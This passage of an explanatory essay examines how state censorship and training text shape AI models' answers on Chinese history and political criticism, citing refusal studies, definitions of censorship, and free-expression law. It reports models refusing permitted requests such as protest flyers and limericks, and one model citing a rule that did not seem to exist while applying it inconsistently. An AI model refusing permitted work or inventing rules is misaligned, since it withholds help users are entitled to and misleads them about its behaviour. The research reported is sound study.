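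The researchers concede that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state control best fits all six. There is strong evidence that state text can shift a model's answers, but it is much less certain how much of the difference between Chinese and English answers such text explains.

The researchers had run most of the tests in 2023 and 2024, so the models were also old by the time the paper came out. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests on newer models. Messing (2026), one of the paper's authors, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases.

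Unlike the other models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, and it used official expressions such as "whole-process people's democracy" in English. That looks more like the work of a developer under Chinese rules than the effect of training on Chinese web pages.

All these tests measure how favourably a model describes a government, which is only indirect evidence of whether it describes history accurately. An answer can be more favourable in Chinese and still report accurately that soldiers killed civilians in 1989. But sanitising events also makes an answer more favourable, and a model that learned the official wording for Mao's rule may well have learned it for the famine under him too.

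### Protest flyers and limericks

Training text can spread a government's praise of itself to other countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) examined whether models also spread restrictions on criticism. The refusal rates given earlier, 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones, come from this study.

The Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), and three were for a yes-or-no opinion, for example on whether to support a leader.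 The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the authorities and a limerick about such violence.

The researchers made each request about four leaders or institutions in each place and repeated it five times. They wrote the requests in English, sent them from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. They turned off the optional safety filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

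The difference between 14 and 34% applies only to the flyers and the ordinary limericks. The models refused 41% of the opinion requests for both groups of countries, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. Refusal rates also varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the requests for critical material about the freer places and 59% of those about the restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

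Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because it could not produce anything that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insulting a monarch. DeepSeek's V3 refused to write a flyer against the Saudi government partly because of international norms about "interference in sovereign states".

Other refusals cited rules that do not seem to exist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, citing a rule that applied "to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. A user who saw only the Erdoğan refusal would reasonably believe that the assistant treated all leaders alike.

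The Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy", in which a company's product applies one state's speech restrictions to users in other countries, whether or not anyone intended it. It gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. Australian law allows them to, but a model might be less willing to help them with a flyer than if they were protesting against events in Chile.

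The wording of the request suggests that the refusals may have been meant to protect users. It began "There is a protest in" and named the country, which implied that someone would hand out the flyer there. A Thai protester can go to prison for such a flyer, and a model trained to keep users safe might refuse for that reason. The answers to the opinion questions support this reading. When models said that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the freer countries. Models were also less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, so admiration for those governments is unlikely to explain the refusals.

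Concern for protesters can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models were also less willing to write limericks about the restrictive governments, and that request didn't mention a protest. It also doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan, where people may criticise their leaders freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China claims the island, but the study didn't test this.

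The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training text, post-training, a deliberate restriction or several of these. It used few requests and picked its ten places by hand. It also tested political criticism, not history, and a model that won't write a flyer against Xi Jinping may still give a full account of the killings in Beijing.

### Claims about China

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), another test from July 2026, dealt more directly with history. It mainly examined whether models would help states spread propaganda. Some models refused often, so the researchers also tested whether they were detecting propaganda or just avoiding politics. They asked 19 models to write social media posts based on 50 well-documented claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. For comparison,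 they used 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. A model counted as complying if its post stated the claim without weakening it.

Compliance fell by less than ten percentage points, or did not fall at all, for ten of the 19 models when the claim was critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claim was critical (83%) than when it was uncontroversial (70%). OpenAI's five models wrote the critical posts less often than the uncontroversial ones, by 12 to 18 points.

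Most of the Chinese models behaved very differently. DeepSeek's V4 Flash complied with 96% of the uncontroversial requests and 18% of the critical ones. Kimi K3's compliance fell from 88% to 24%, partly because a filter run by its maker, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests. But compliance by GLM 5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, fell only from 99% to 92%, which is further evidence that Chinese companies have some discretion.

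Both July tests included Llama 4 Maverick. In the Oversight Board's test, it refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, but here it complied on 86% of the claims critical of China and 91% of the uncontroversial ones. The comparison is rough because the two teams reached the model through different services, though it suggests that its refusals applied to campaigning against Xi and hardly affected statements of fact about China.

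These results are consistent with the findings about training text. Quelle and colleagues wrote only in English, the language in which Waight and colleagues found American models less favourable to Beijing. Quelle and colleagues also supplied the claim and asked the model to turn it into a post. A model could do that with a sentence about Tiananmen and still leave out the killings when someone asks in Chinese what happened in 1989.

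### Censorship by intention and by effect

Writers use the word "censorship" in two senses. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) applies it to the Oversight Board's findings, although the Board found no evidence that anyone had ordered the refusals. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* attributes the slant in American models to something subtler than "the heavy hand of government censors."

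Censorship can be defined by intention or by effect. Under the first definition, someone censors when they act in order to stop people from saying or learning something, even if they mean well. Under the second, censorship occurs whenever a restriction on speech leaves people less able to say or learn something, regardless of who passed the restriction on or what they intended.

The second definition has to mention a restriction, because otherwise every gap in a model's information would count. A model with little information about Guinea's history also leaves its users worse off, but it would be odd to call that censorship.

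Suppose first that an official orders a company to make its assistant refuse questions about June 1989, and the company obeys. Under both definitions, this is censorship if the order works. The definitions differ if a filter misses an answer, because the user who reads it has lost nothing, even though the official meant to keep it from her. The official is to blame, as is the company to the extent that it had a choice, and the remedy is to withdraw the order.

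The flyers against the Thai king are a less clear case. Suppose that nobody at the company meant to protect him, and that the model became reluctant because its training text described Thai prosecutions, or because of post-training meant to keep users safe. If censorship requires intent, the refusal is just a fault in the product. If censorship is defined by its effect, the refusal may qualify, but only if Thai law led to it, which the Board could not establish. Defining censorship by its effect therefore still requires finding the cause of the refusal, though not what anyone intended.

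That is a practical advantage, since outsiders can measure refusals but can't read a company's internal messages. It also offers a remedy, which is to make the same request about many countries and retrain the model if the answers differ without good reason. Defining censorship by intention offers no remedy here, because there is no order to withdraw. A company could also use that definition to avoid blame by truthfully saying that no government had told it to do anything.

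In this case the developer is to blame for carelessness, and the more it knows, the more it is to blame. Before anyone had run such a test, a developer could fairly say that the pattern came as a surprise. A developer that has read the Board's figures and does nothing has chosen to keep a pattern it didn't choose to create.

In the hardest case, the sources no longer exist. Officials in one province might pulp the newspapers that reported a famine and later delete survivors' memoirs from the web. Years afterwards, a company in Canada could train a model on what remains, and when a pupil asks about the year of the famine, the model could describe a record harvest.

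The officials censored the newspapers and memoirs, but the Canadian company hasn't tried to hide anything. By the test for withholding, the model hasn't withheld anything either, because it never had the account. The pupil is still worse off than someone who gets a refusal. A developer can undo a refusal by changing a filter or retraining the model, and a user may get around it by rephrasing the question, but no rephrasing will produce an account the model never learned. This is the loss Arendt feared, and it is more complete than any that an order to a chatbot could cause.

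Most of the blame belongs to the officials, even if they had never heard of language models, because they destroyed the records to keep people such as the pupil from finding out about the famine. The company is at fault only if it had reason to know that the records were unreliable and still let its model give confident answers.

Retraining the model on the same text would achieve nothing, so the company would need other sources, such as foreign newspapers, survivors' testimony or archives like China Digital Times. Where none exist, the model should say that the record is poor. Removing propaganda from the training text can't bring back the missing account, and it is difficult, because a developer that blocked every known Chinese government and news site would still miss about 88% of the matching documents in CulturaX. Waight and colleagues also warn against translating every Chinese question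 into English behind the scenes, which would remove the difference between Chinese and English answers but leave the state's influence on the training text in place.

Real cases usually fall between the last two. China's censors have not destroyed every account of 1989, and training data that includes English as well as Chinese text will contain many of them. The *Nature* study found something closer to crowding out, in which official wording is so common that it shapes the answer even though other accounts survive.

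Calling any of this censorship without a censor is therefore slightly misleading. Thai legislators meant to restrict criticism of the king, and Chinese propaganda officials meant to control what newspapers print, but they probably did not intend to influence an American chatbot. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the researchers behind the *Nature* study, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to do so, but predicts that they will.

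Russia may already be trying to do on purpose what China seems to have done by accident. According to Quelle and colleagues, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and some observers think its aim was to get them into training data. Slanted answers misinform users equally whether or not anyone planned them, but people who plan them are more to blame.

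The two definitions are useful for different purposes. Effect is the better basis for deciding what to fix, since a user in Brisbane needs the flyer whatever the reason for the refusal. Intention matters more when someone is accused of wrongdoing. An engineer whose model learned official phrases from a machine manufacturer's website has not done what a propaganda official does, and calling both censors would make the official's conduct sound more ordinary than it is.

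The second premise of the argument against refusals is only that the assistant withholds an account "because of a state", so it can be true even if nobody gave an order. The conclusion that the state and the developer share the responsibility is harder to defend in such cases, because a developer that trains on the open web may not know that anything is missing, while one that obeys an order knows what it is hiding.

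## What people lose when an assistant will not tell them

The third premise of the argument against refusals is that they make people less able to learn what happened. An obvious objection is that a refusal is only a nuisance, because nobody depends on one assistant. When DeepSeek's app erased its answer about Tank Man, the Reddit user who had asked could have asked ChatGPT instead, checked Wikipedia or borrowed a book.

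For that user, the objection is mostly right. But the premise is that people are "less able", not "unable", so it can be true even when the answer exists elsewhere. The size of the loss depends on who is asking and where. The objection fails in at least four situations: when the person has no access to another source, when she doesn't know that anything is missing, when she doesn't want to look further, and when her other sources run on the same model.

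No published study appears to have measured how refusals affect people's knowledge of history. Liu and colleagues, like others who have tested Chinese models, measured what the models refuse, not what users know afterwards. The evidence about users comes from research on older kinds of censorship and on AI-written text in general, so applying it to refusals takes some guesswork.

### When no other source is open

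Most people who rely on Chinese assistants live in China. More than 700 million people there were using generative AI by the end of June 2026, and 76% of them used it to answer questions, according to official figures in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that in May, Doubao's app had 382 million monthly users, Qwen's 167 million and DeepSeek's 130 million. An earlier official survey, described in China Daily's *Generative AI users in China reach 515 million by June 2025* (2025), found that more than 90% of users choose a Chinese model first. This is weak evidence that they prefer Chinese models, because the leading American assistants are not officially available in mainland China.

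The usual alternatives to an assistant are restricted too. The Great Firewall blocks Google, YouTube and many foreign news sites, and censors control what Chinese publishers print. Private conversation is also affected. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a man who used WeChat, China's main messaging app, to send a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping's remark on immortality. The message appeared on his computer, disappeared from his phone and never reached the colleague.

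Trying a second Chinese assistant helps with some subjects. For example, DeepSeek would not describe the 2023 trial of two journalists, but Ernie and Doubao did. However, most Chinese services block the question about Tiananmen Square in 1989, so switching assistants usually won't help with that subject.

Even for June 1989, "no other source" is a slight exaggeration. People in China can get past the Great Firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. In the mid-2010s, VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month. Other sources are therefore inconvenient for most Chinese users to reach, and this matters almost as much as if they were completely blocked.

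Outside China, few people depend on an assistant alone. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), an international survey, found that 10% of people get news from a chatbot each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest adults, 17% use chatbots for news. These figures are only about news, and a pupil writing an essay may well rely on an assistant more for history than for news.

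### When the user does not know that anything is missing

People can only look for a historical account if they suspect it exists. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) said that only half of internet users in Chinese cities knew the Great Firewall existed, and that people who run into censorship may mistake it for an internet error or a computer problem. DeepSeek's "beyond my current scope" is also easy to mistake for a technical problem. A sanitised answer is even harder to recognise as censorship because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

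People could protect themselves by checking the sources behind an answer, but many don't. The Reuters Institute found that 9% of people across 27 countries and territories used chatbots for news, while 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is fewer than half of the chatbot users, and people tend to overstate such habits.

Some people also use assistants to decide which sources to trust. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom. If the assistant follows an official line, its users may reject an accurate newspaper because it contradicts the government.

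The danger depends on whether readers absorb what an assistant tells them. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Americans read a summary of a historical event, such as the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and then took a short test. Those who read an AI-written summary remembered more facts than those who read an expert blog post or a Wikipedia article, even when the researchers had given the AI summary a political slant. In the first experiment, the researchers had given ChatGPT the test questions and answers to make sure its summary covered them, which may have made those facts easier to spot.

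In seven other experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who used chatbot digests learned faster than those who did ordinary web searches, but could offer fewer concrete facts afterwards. The experiments, reported in Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*, covered subjects such as gardening and scams. Their findings are compatible with Karell and colleagues' result, because Karell's team gave everyone a finished text, whereas people who search for themselves have to compare sources and decide what matters. An assistant may help people remember a short account but be a poor way to find out that another one exists.

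A second analysis, apparently of the same 1,912 readers, looked at their opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared Wikipedia's summaries of the Seattle strike and a 1968 student protest with ordinary, liberal-slanted and conservative-slanted summaries by GPT-4o. All of them kept to accurate facts. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the ordinary AI summaries, 3.67 after the liberal ones and 3.36 after the conservative ones.

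These shifts are small, and the researchers could not detect the one caused by the ordinary summaries when they looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell called the effects "modest" but thought they "could compound" with frequent use. Another experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), showed 2,004 people mock search results on four public debates. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with people who saw none.

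None of this research tested whether people come to believe something false about the past. Slanting an accurate account of a strike is much milder than leaving the deaths out of an account of a massacre. The omission would probably do more damage, at least to someone who had never heard of the deaths, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the user has no wish to look

In 2015, the economists Chen and Yang began testing what happens when people can bypass the Great Firewall. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), they recruited 1,800 students at two elite universities in Beijing and randomly assigned them to groups. One group kept the ordinary censored internet. The others got a free tool for bypassing censorship for 18 months, and the researchers recorded which foreign websites they visited. The researchers also encouraged some students with the tool to read blocked foreign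 news over four months. This included paying them a few dollars for correctly answering questions about current events, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the tool, and almost none of those who did spent any time on blocked news sites. Encouragement had a much larger effect, and the encouraged students kept reading after the payments stopped. Chinese media printed almost nothing about the Cultural Revolution (Mao's decade of political purges) around its fiftieth anniversary in 2016. In that period, the encouraged students spent an average of nine minutes on the *New York Times* website, while those with access alone spent about two.

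The reading had lasting effects on the encouraged students. They knew more about censored current events and politically sensitive events of the recent past. They were more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy, and more of them planned to attend graduate school abroad. When their free access ended, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news because they had grown up without it, and that fear had probably not been holding them back.

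When one student read about a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The researchers calculated that this effect was too small for the news to reach most students if only a few were reading it. But if every student had received both the tool and the encouragement, all of them would have become informed.

Roberts's account of censorship helps explain the result. She describes three methods: fear, which means threatening people for what they say; friction, which means making information take more time or money to get; and flooding, which means burying awkward news under a mass of other material. Chinese officials mostly reserve fear for journalists, activists and other prominent people. Everyone else faces friction, which determined people overcome by spending the extra time or money, while the rest settle for other information.

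In surveys that Roberts cites, only 3 to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. Many who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too bothersome. Very few mentioned fear. VPN users were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest, so requiring extra effort keeps information from the people with the fewest other ways to get it.

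An assistant's refusal adds this kind of friction. A user in New York can get around it in a few seconds by opening another browser tab. Even that delay may put some people off, since small delays can sharply reduce readers' attention, as China Books Review's *Behind the Great Firewall* notes in its account of Roberts's research. A user in Chongqing needs a VPN and some idea of what to look for.

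Someone who asks an assistant about June 1989 already wants to know, unlike most of the Beijing students. The experiment can't show how easily a refusal would discourage her, but it does suggest that such curiosity is rare in a censored country and that satisfying it once can lead to years of reading. A refusal may therefore waste a rare chance to start that reading.

An assistant can also tell people things they did not ask about. A student who asks how China's economic reforms developed in the 1980s might learn from a good answer that the party's general secretary lost his job over the protests of 1989. She was not looking for that, and access to unblocked websites would not have brought it to her attention. If the assistant leaves it out, a count of refusals will not include the omission.

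### When the other sources run on the same model

Switching apps doesn't help a user check an answer if both apps use the same model. Global Voices reports that Baidu, China's most popular search engine, and the social media platform Weibo have built DeepSeek into their services. A user who gets the official version of an event from DeepSeek's app and then searches Baidu may read much the same version there, and could reasonably take this for confirmation.

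Other countries now use Chinese models widely too. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (March 2026) reported that DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals were competing on the global market, although when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, observers had expected censorship to hold Chinese assistants back abroad. AP (2026) found that cheap, open Chinese models were gaining users in the United States.

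Alibaba's Qwen is the most striking case, with more than three billion downloads in about six months. CBS News mentioned that total in its October report on the model's gaps and corporate users. In the same period, developers downloaded Google's open models 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) takes these figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) also reports Qwen's lead. It adds that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and that other developers have made over 300,000 more from them.

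Developers usually adapt an existing model rather than train a new one. In the first half of 2025, Qwen was the starting point for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, according to Colville and colleagues. They point out that the licences don't oblige a company to name the model underneath its product. Two assistants with different names may therefore be built on the same model without their users being able to tell. The Jamestown Foundation warns that adapting Chinese models can copy their built-in controls at scale.

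Download counts are a poor measure of how many people read a model's answers, however. One company's computers may download the same file thousands of times, and many downloaded models never answer a question from the public. Airbnb and Uber customers presumably ask about bookings and fares, not history. The figures show that many products could have the same omissions, but not how many people outside China have asked one of them about Chinese history and believed the answer.

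Independent sources could also become scarcer if people read AI summaries instead of visiting the sources themselves. Karell and colleagues note that Wikipedia has reported a substantial drop in traffic, which it blames on generative AI summarising its articles. Advice to look things up elsewhere is useful only if enough people keep visiting and maintaining those other sources.

### Can anyone simply repair the model?

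Some argue that a free Chinese model with open weights takes nothing away from anyone, because its restrictions are easy to remove. Anyone with the skill can retrain a downloaded copy, and developers have published versions that they describe as "uncensored". On this view, the model may even leave people better informed, since a school or newspaper with little money can get a capable model and correct it. In early 2025 one Silicon Valley chief executive dismissed DeepSeek's restrictions as "half-baked PRC censorship".

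The China Media Project replied that this treats refusals as the whole of Chinese information control and overlooks the Party's "guidance" of public opinion. Training a model to stop refusing does not by itself change what it says when it does answer.

An earthquake struck Sichuan province in May 2008, and thousands of children died when their schools collapsed. In some of those towns older buildings stayed up, and parents blamed shoddy construction. The authorities soon steered Chinese media away from the schools and towards the rescue effort. China Media Project asked DeepSeek's R1, in Chinese, how many pupils had died in the badly built schools. R1's reasoning included an official estimate of about 5,000 and the fact that others dispute it. Its answer left out the number, praised the government's rapid response and "deep sorrow", and referred the user to official statistics.

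An "uncensored" version followed the same pattern. It looked only for official data and treated the government as the one source of accurate information about China. When the testers asked it in English how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, it answered 50 to 60%, then gave several reasons to doubt that figure. When they asked how many people in Britain identify as Scottish, it gave the percentages without warnings.

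This is a good reply, but it rests on a small test. China Media Project asked a few questions, gave no counts, and used a smaller model than R1 for the altered version. The larger study by Colville and colleagues supports the reply, but the altered models described by Albergotti and by Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that developers can remove a good deal of the control if they know what to look for. Refusals are the easy part to remove because anyone can check whether they are gone, but a developer has to know about the Sichuan schools to correct an answer about them.

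The bigger weakness of the argument is that a repaired model helps only the people who use it. Presumably, nearly everyone in China who uses DeepSeek's app uses the unmodified model. Chinese law would also prevent a company from offering them a version that freely discussed June 1989. Abroad, each firm that builds on the model would have to notice the problem and decide that fixing it is worth the money.

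### A survivor, a younger scholar and collective memory

A whole society can also lose its collective memory, the knowledge of the past that its members share and older people pass on to the young.

In June 2025 two Chinese exiles, Jianli Yang and Deyu Wang, described a small test of AI models in Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025). Yang survived the 1989 killings in Beijing. Wang, a younger scholar who had taught in China, had known nothing of the truth about them until recently. They asked two American and two Chinese models to introduce the "Tiananmen Incident" in about 1,000 words. ChatGPT and Grok gave accounts that matched what Yang and Wang knew. DeepSeek and Ernie gave the same stock reply, word for word, and suggested a change of subject.

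Yang and Wang then tried a question that didn't ask for any history. They wrote that a daughter had asked about the incident and that her parent wanted to avoid the topic, and asked how to respond to her. Both Chinese models refused again, although advice on avoiding the topic would have helped the government keep the incident secret.

Yang needed none of these answers, because he was there. As long as enough people like him are alive and willing to talk, those who know them lose little when an assistant refuses to answer. But somebody who was 20 in 1989 is now 57, and many witnesses in China have kept quiet, even with their own children. People of Wang's age have to learn about the killings from records. If the one they consult most often is an assistant that won't discuss the subject, they may never know to ask their parents about it.

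The small effect that Chen and Yang found among roommates makes this more worrying, because collective memory depends on people passing things on. Even students who had read about a censored event told their roommates only part of it. The permanent loss that Arendt feared is unlikely for June 1989, since plenty of records survive abroad. But common knowledge of it among Chinese people could still disappear, and an archive in California would not replace that.

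Wang's own story is the best evidence against this gloomy view. He collected enough fragments to see that something was badly wrong with what he had learned, and he became a human rights advocate. He did this without an assistant's help, in a country that censors many other sources besides chatbots. But it took him many years, and he was a scholar. His case shows that a persistent person can recover the facts, but it doesn't show that most people will.

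The test is weak evidence about the models because it covered only four chatbots and a handful of questions, and campaigners wrote it up for an outlet that the US government has funded. But larger studies have found the same refusals, and the account of growing up without the facts doesn't depend on the test.

### Refusals that draw attention

A conspicuous refusal may also draw attention to what it was meant to hide. News outlets around the world reported that DeepSeek's answer about Tank Man had vanished, for example, and some readers must have learned about the photograph from those stories.

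Hobbs and Roberts (2018) conclude in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that new censorship can widen access to information for a substantial part of the population. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Overall use of Instagram in mainland China fell, but many people, apparently millions, installed a VPN to keep using it. They then discovered that the VPN also gave them access to Twitter and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that had long been blocked. VPN downloads also jumped after a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin in 2015. In Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* (2020), Roberts calls such moments the "Achilles heel" of friction.

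Visible censorship can also reduce support for a government. Roberts found that people who experienced censorship in an experiment became less likely to approve of it, and surveys in China show that people who have a post removed are more often angry than afraid. A refusal might even make users harder to persuade with the assistant's other answers. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, conversations with ChatGPT about an economic misconception changed fewer minds when people had been led to see it as politically biased. Someone who has watched DeepSeek erase a sentence about Tiananmen may trust it less when it praises the government.

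Counting on this would be unwise. Instagram's users noticed the block because it took away something they used every day. DeepSeek never answered questions about June 1989, so its refusals don't interrupt anyone's habits. The stories about Tank Man appeared mostly in countries where people could already read about him. A Chinese newspaper could not have printed them, and a user in Chongqing who gets the same stock message can't learn from the news what it means.

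If refusals attract attention, a government that wants to censor history has reason to use fewer of them and more bland answers. China's limit on refusals already pushes developers in that direction. A student who reads that the authorities restored order in the summer of 1989 sees no text vanish that might make her suspicious, and she may believe she has learned what happened.

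## Free expression: whose right it is, and when a limit is justified

Keeping a true fact from people does not always wrong them. Few people object when a court keeps a rape victim's name secret, because the secrecy protects her. The argument against refusals therefore needs its fourth premise, that no legitimate aim justifies withholding the account. Governments that restrict talk of the past offer aims for doing so, and international human rights law has a test for judging those aims. But the test protects a right, and it isn't obvious who holds that right when a program writes the answer.

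### The user, the developer and the business in between

Suppose a government forbids assistants to describe the killings of June 1989. A user who asks about them doesn't get the information she wanted. The developer may object too, because it chose the training text and the rules for answering, and may regard the answers as its own publications. A business between the developer and the user may also have an interest, such as a textbook publisher that has built a history tutor on Alibaba's Qwen and wants its pupils to learn about 1989.

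An AI model has no rights of its own. A US appeals court refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat because a cat is not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. In *The Listener's First Amendment*, Dobson Santiago notes that the ruling left open whether someone who wanted to hear the cat had a claim.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in 1965. A federal law made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The post office held back the writer Corliss Lamont's copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese state magazine, and he sued and won. He had his own right to read the magazine, so he didn't need to show that the Chinese government had free-speech rights in the United States. Dobson Santiago thinks the same reasoning covers chatbots.

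Lawyers at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in Washington in September 2026 also put users' rights first. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said he deliberately listed AI companies' rights third, after people's right to receive information and their right to use tools for speech. He compared a chatbot's user to a reader of Aristotle, who has a right to read the work even though its long-dead author has no rights. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center warned that only some of a developer's design choices express anything.

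A developer's right to free expression can also work against the user. If DeepSeek wanted to describe the killings, a ban would restrict its expression. But a developer that preferred to avoid the subject could claim a right not to discuss it.

The textbook publisher has the most to lose from a refusal it didn't choose, because it can't read the model's account or pass it on. An airline, by contrast, may reasonably set its booking assistant to decline all questions about history, since its passengers came for something else and the rule applies equally to every event.

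### What Article 19 protects

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, regardless of frontiers". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) applies this to electronic and internet-based expression, and permits states to restrict systems such as search engines only under the article's conditions.

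The words "seek" and "receive" matter most for AI assistants. If the article protected only speakers, a court would first have to decide whether a model's output is anybody's speech, and lawyers disagree about that. The reader's interest is easier to identify, because someone who wants to know how many people died in Beijing has the same reason for wanting the answer whether a historian or a program wrote it.

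Like the right to the truth, this is a claim against the state, so it does not entitle her to an answer from any particular source. The article mainly requires the state not to prevent sources from informing her, and to give the public access to records it holds. The evidence of state direction therefore matters a great deal.

A state may limit expression if the limit passes a three-part test. First, the limit must be set by a public law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids and that doesn't let officials restrict whatever they like. Second, it must serve one of the aims listed in the article: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate, which the committee takes to mean the least intrusive measure that would work.

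A state that limits expression has to show precisely what the threat is and that there is what the committee calls "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". A general worry that a subject is sensitive isn't enough.

China has not ratified the Covenant, so a Chinese user can't invoke the test against her government, but the test can still serve as a standard for judging the government's actions. Article 35 of China's own constitution promises freedom of speech, though Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms in ways that harm the interests of the state.

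### Mill's arguments and a refusing assistant

The best-known reasons for valuing such a right come from *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argued that an opinion someone wants to silence may be true, and that anyone who silences it assumes they cannot be wrong. An opinion that is mostly false may still contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is completely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They will not understand the reasons for it, and in time they may forget what it means.

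Mill thought that silencing an opinion mainly harms those who might have heard it, including later generations. So although he was writing about people, and an assistant that refuses to answer is not a silenced person, his arguments don't depend on who or what would have spoken.

Mill's argument from fallibility applies to June 1989 even though the shooting is well documented and China's government doesn't deny that soldiers fired. Officials object that discussing it does harm, but Mill argued that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, as open to mistakes as any other. An official who forbids the subject because it would cause unrest is assuming that he can't be wrong about the unrest, and the ban makes it harder for anyone to correct him.

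Mill's argument about partial truth is more useful for the disputed parts of the story, such as its causes and whether to call the event a "massacre" or a "rebellion". It is also a reason to protect some of what the government says. An account that left out the burning vehicles and the dead soldiers would be incomplete, so Mill would have wanted an assistant to include both the official version and the evidence against it.

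Mill's argument that unchallenged beliefs decay applies most of all to the official version. A student in Chongqing who has only read that the authorities restored order can repeat the claim but couldn't defend it to someone who was there. The argument is also a problem for people who want assistants to refuse Holocaust denial, because Mill thought people understand a truth better when they hear it attacked. Still, an assistant can describe what deniers claim and show why it is false without writing denial for someone to publish. Mill would probably have found this second best, since he wanted people to hear arguments from those who believed them.

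Mill called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods" people repeat, and pointed out that persecutors have often succeeded. He feared pressure from society and custom as much as pressure from governments, so a private company's refusals would have worried him too. American law views such refusals differently.

### A private company's refusal under American law

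The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, not private companies. If OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would no longer discuss Tiananmen Square, users would have no constitutional case against it. The company might have a constitutional defence against a law requiring it to discuss the subject.

The main support for such a defence is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. Texas had forbidden large platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had passed a similar law. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also said that a platform, like a newspaper editor, makes editorial choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts. A state may not override those choices to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

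The court relied partly on a 1974 case about a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The judges in that case accepted that a few media companies had great power over public opinion, but they thought government control of the content would be worse. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the court did not need to discuss editorial choice to decide *Moody*.

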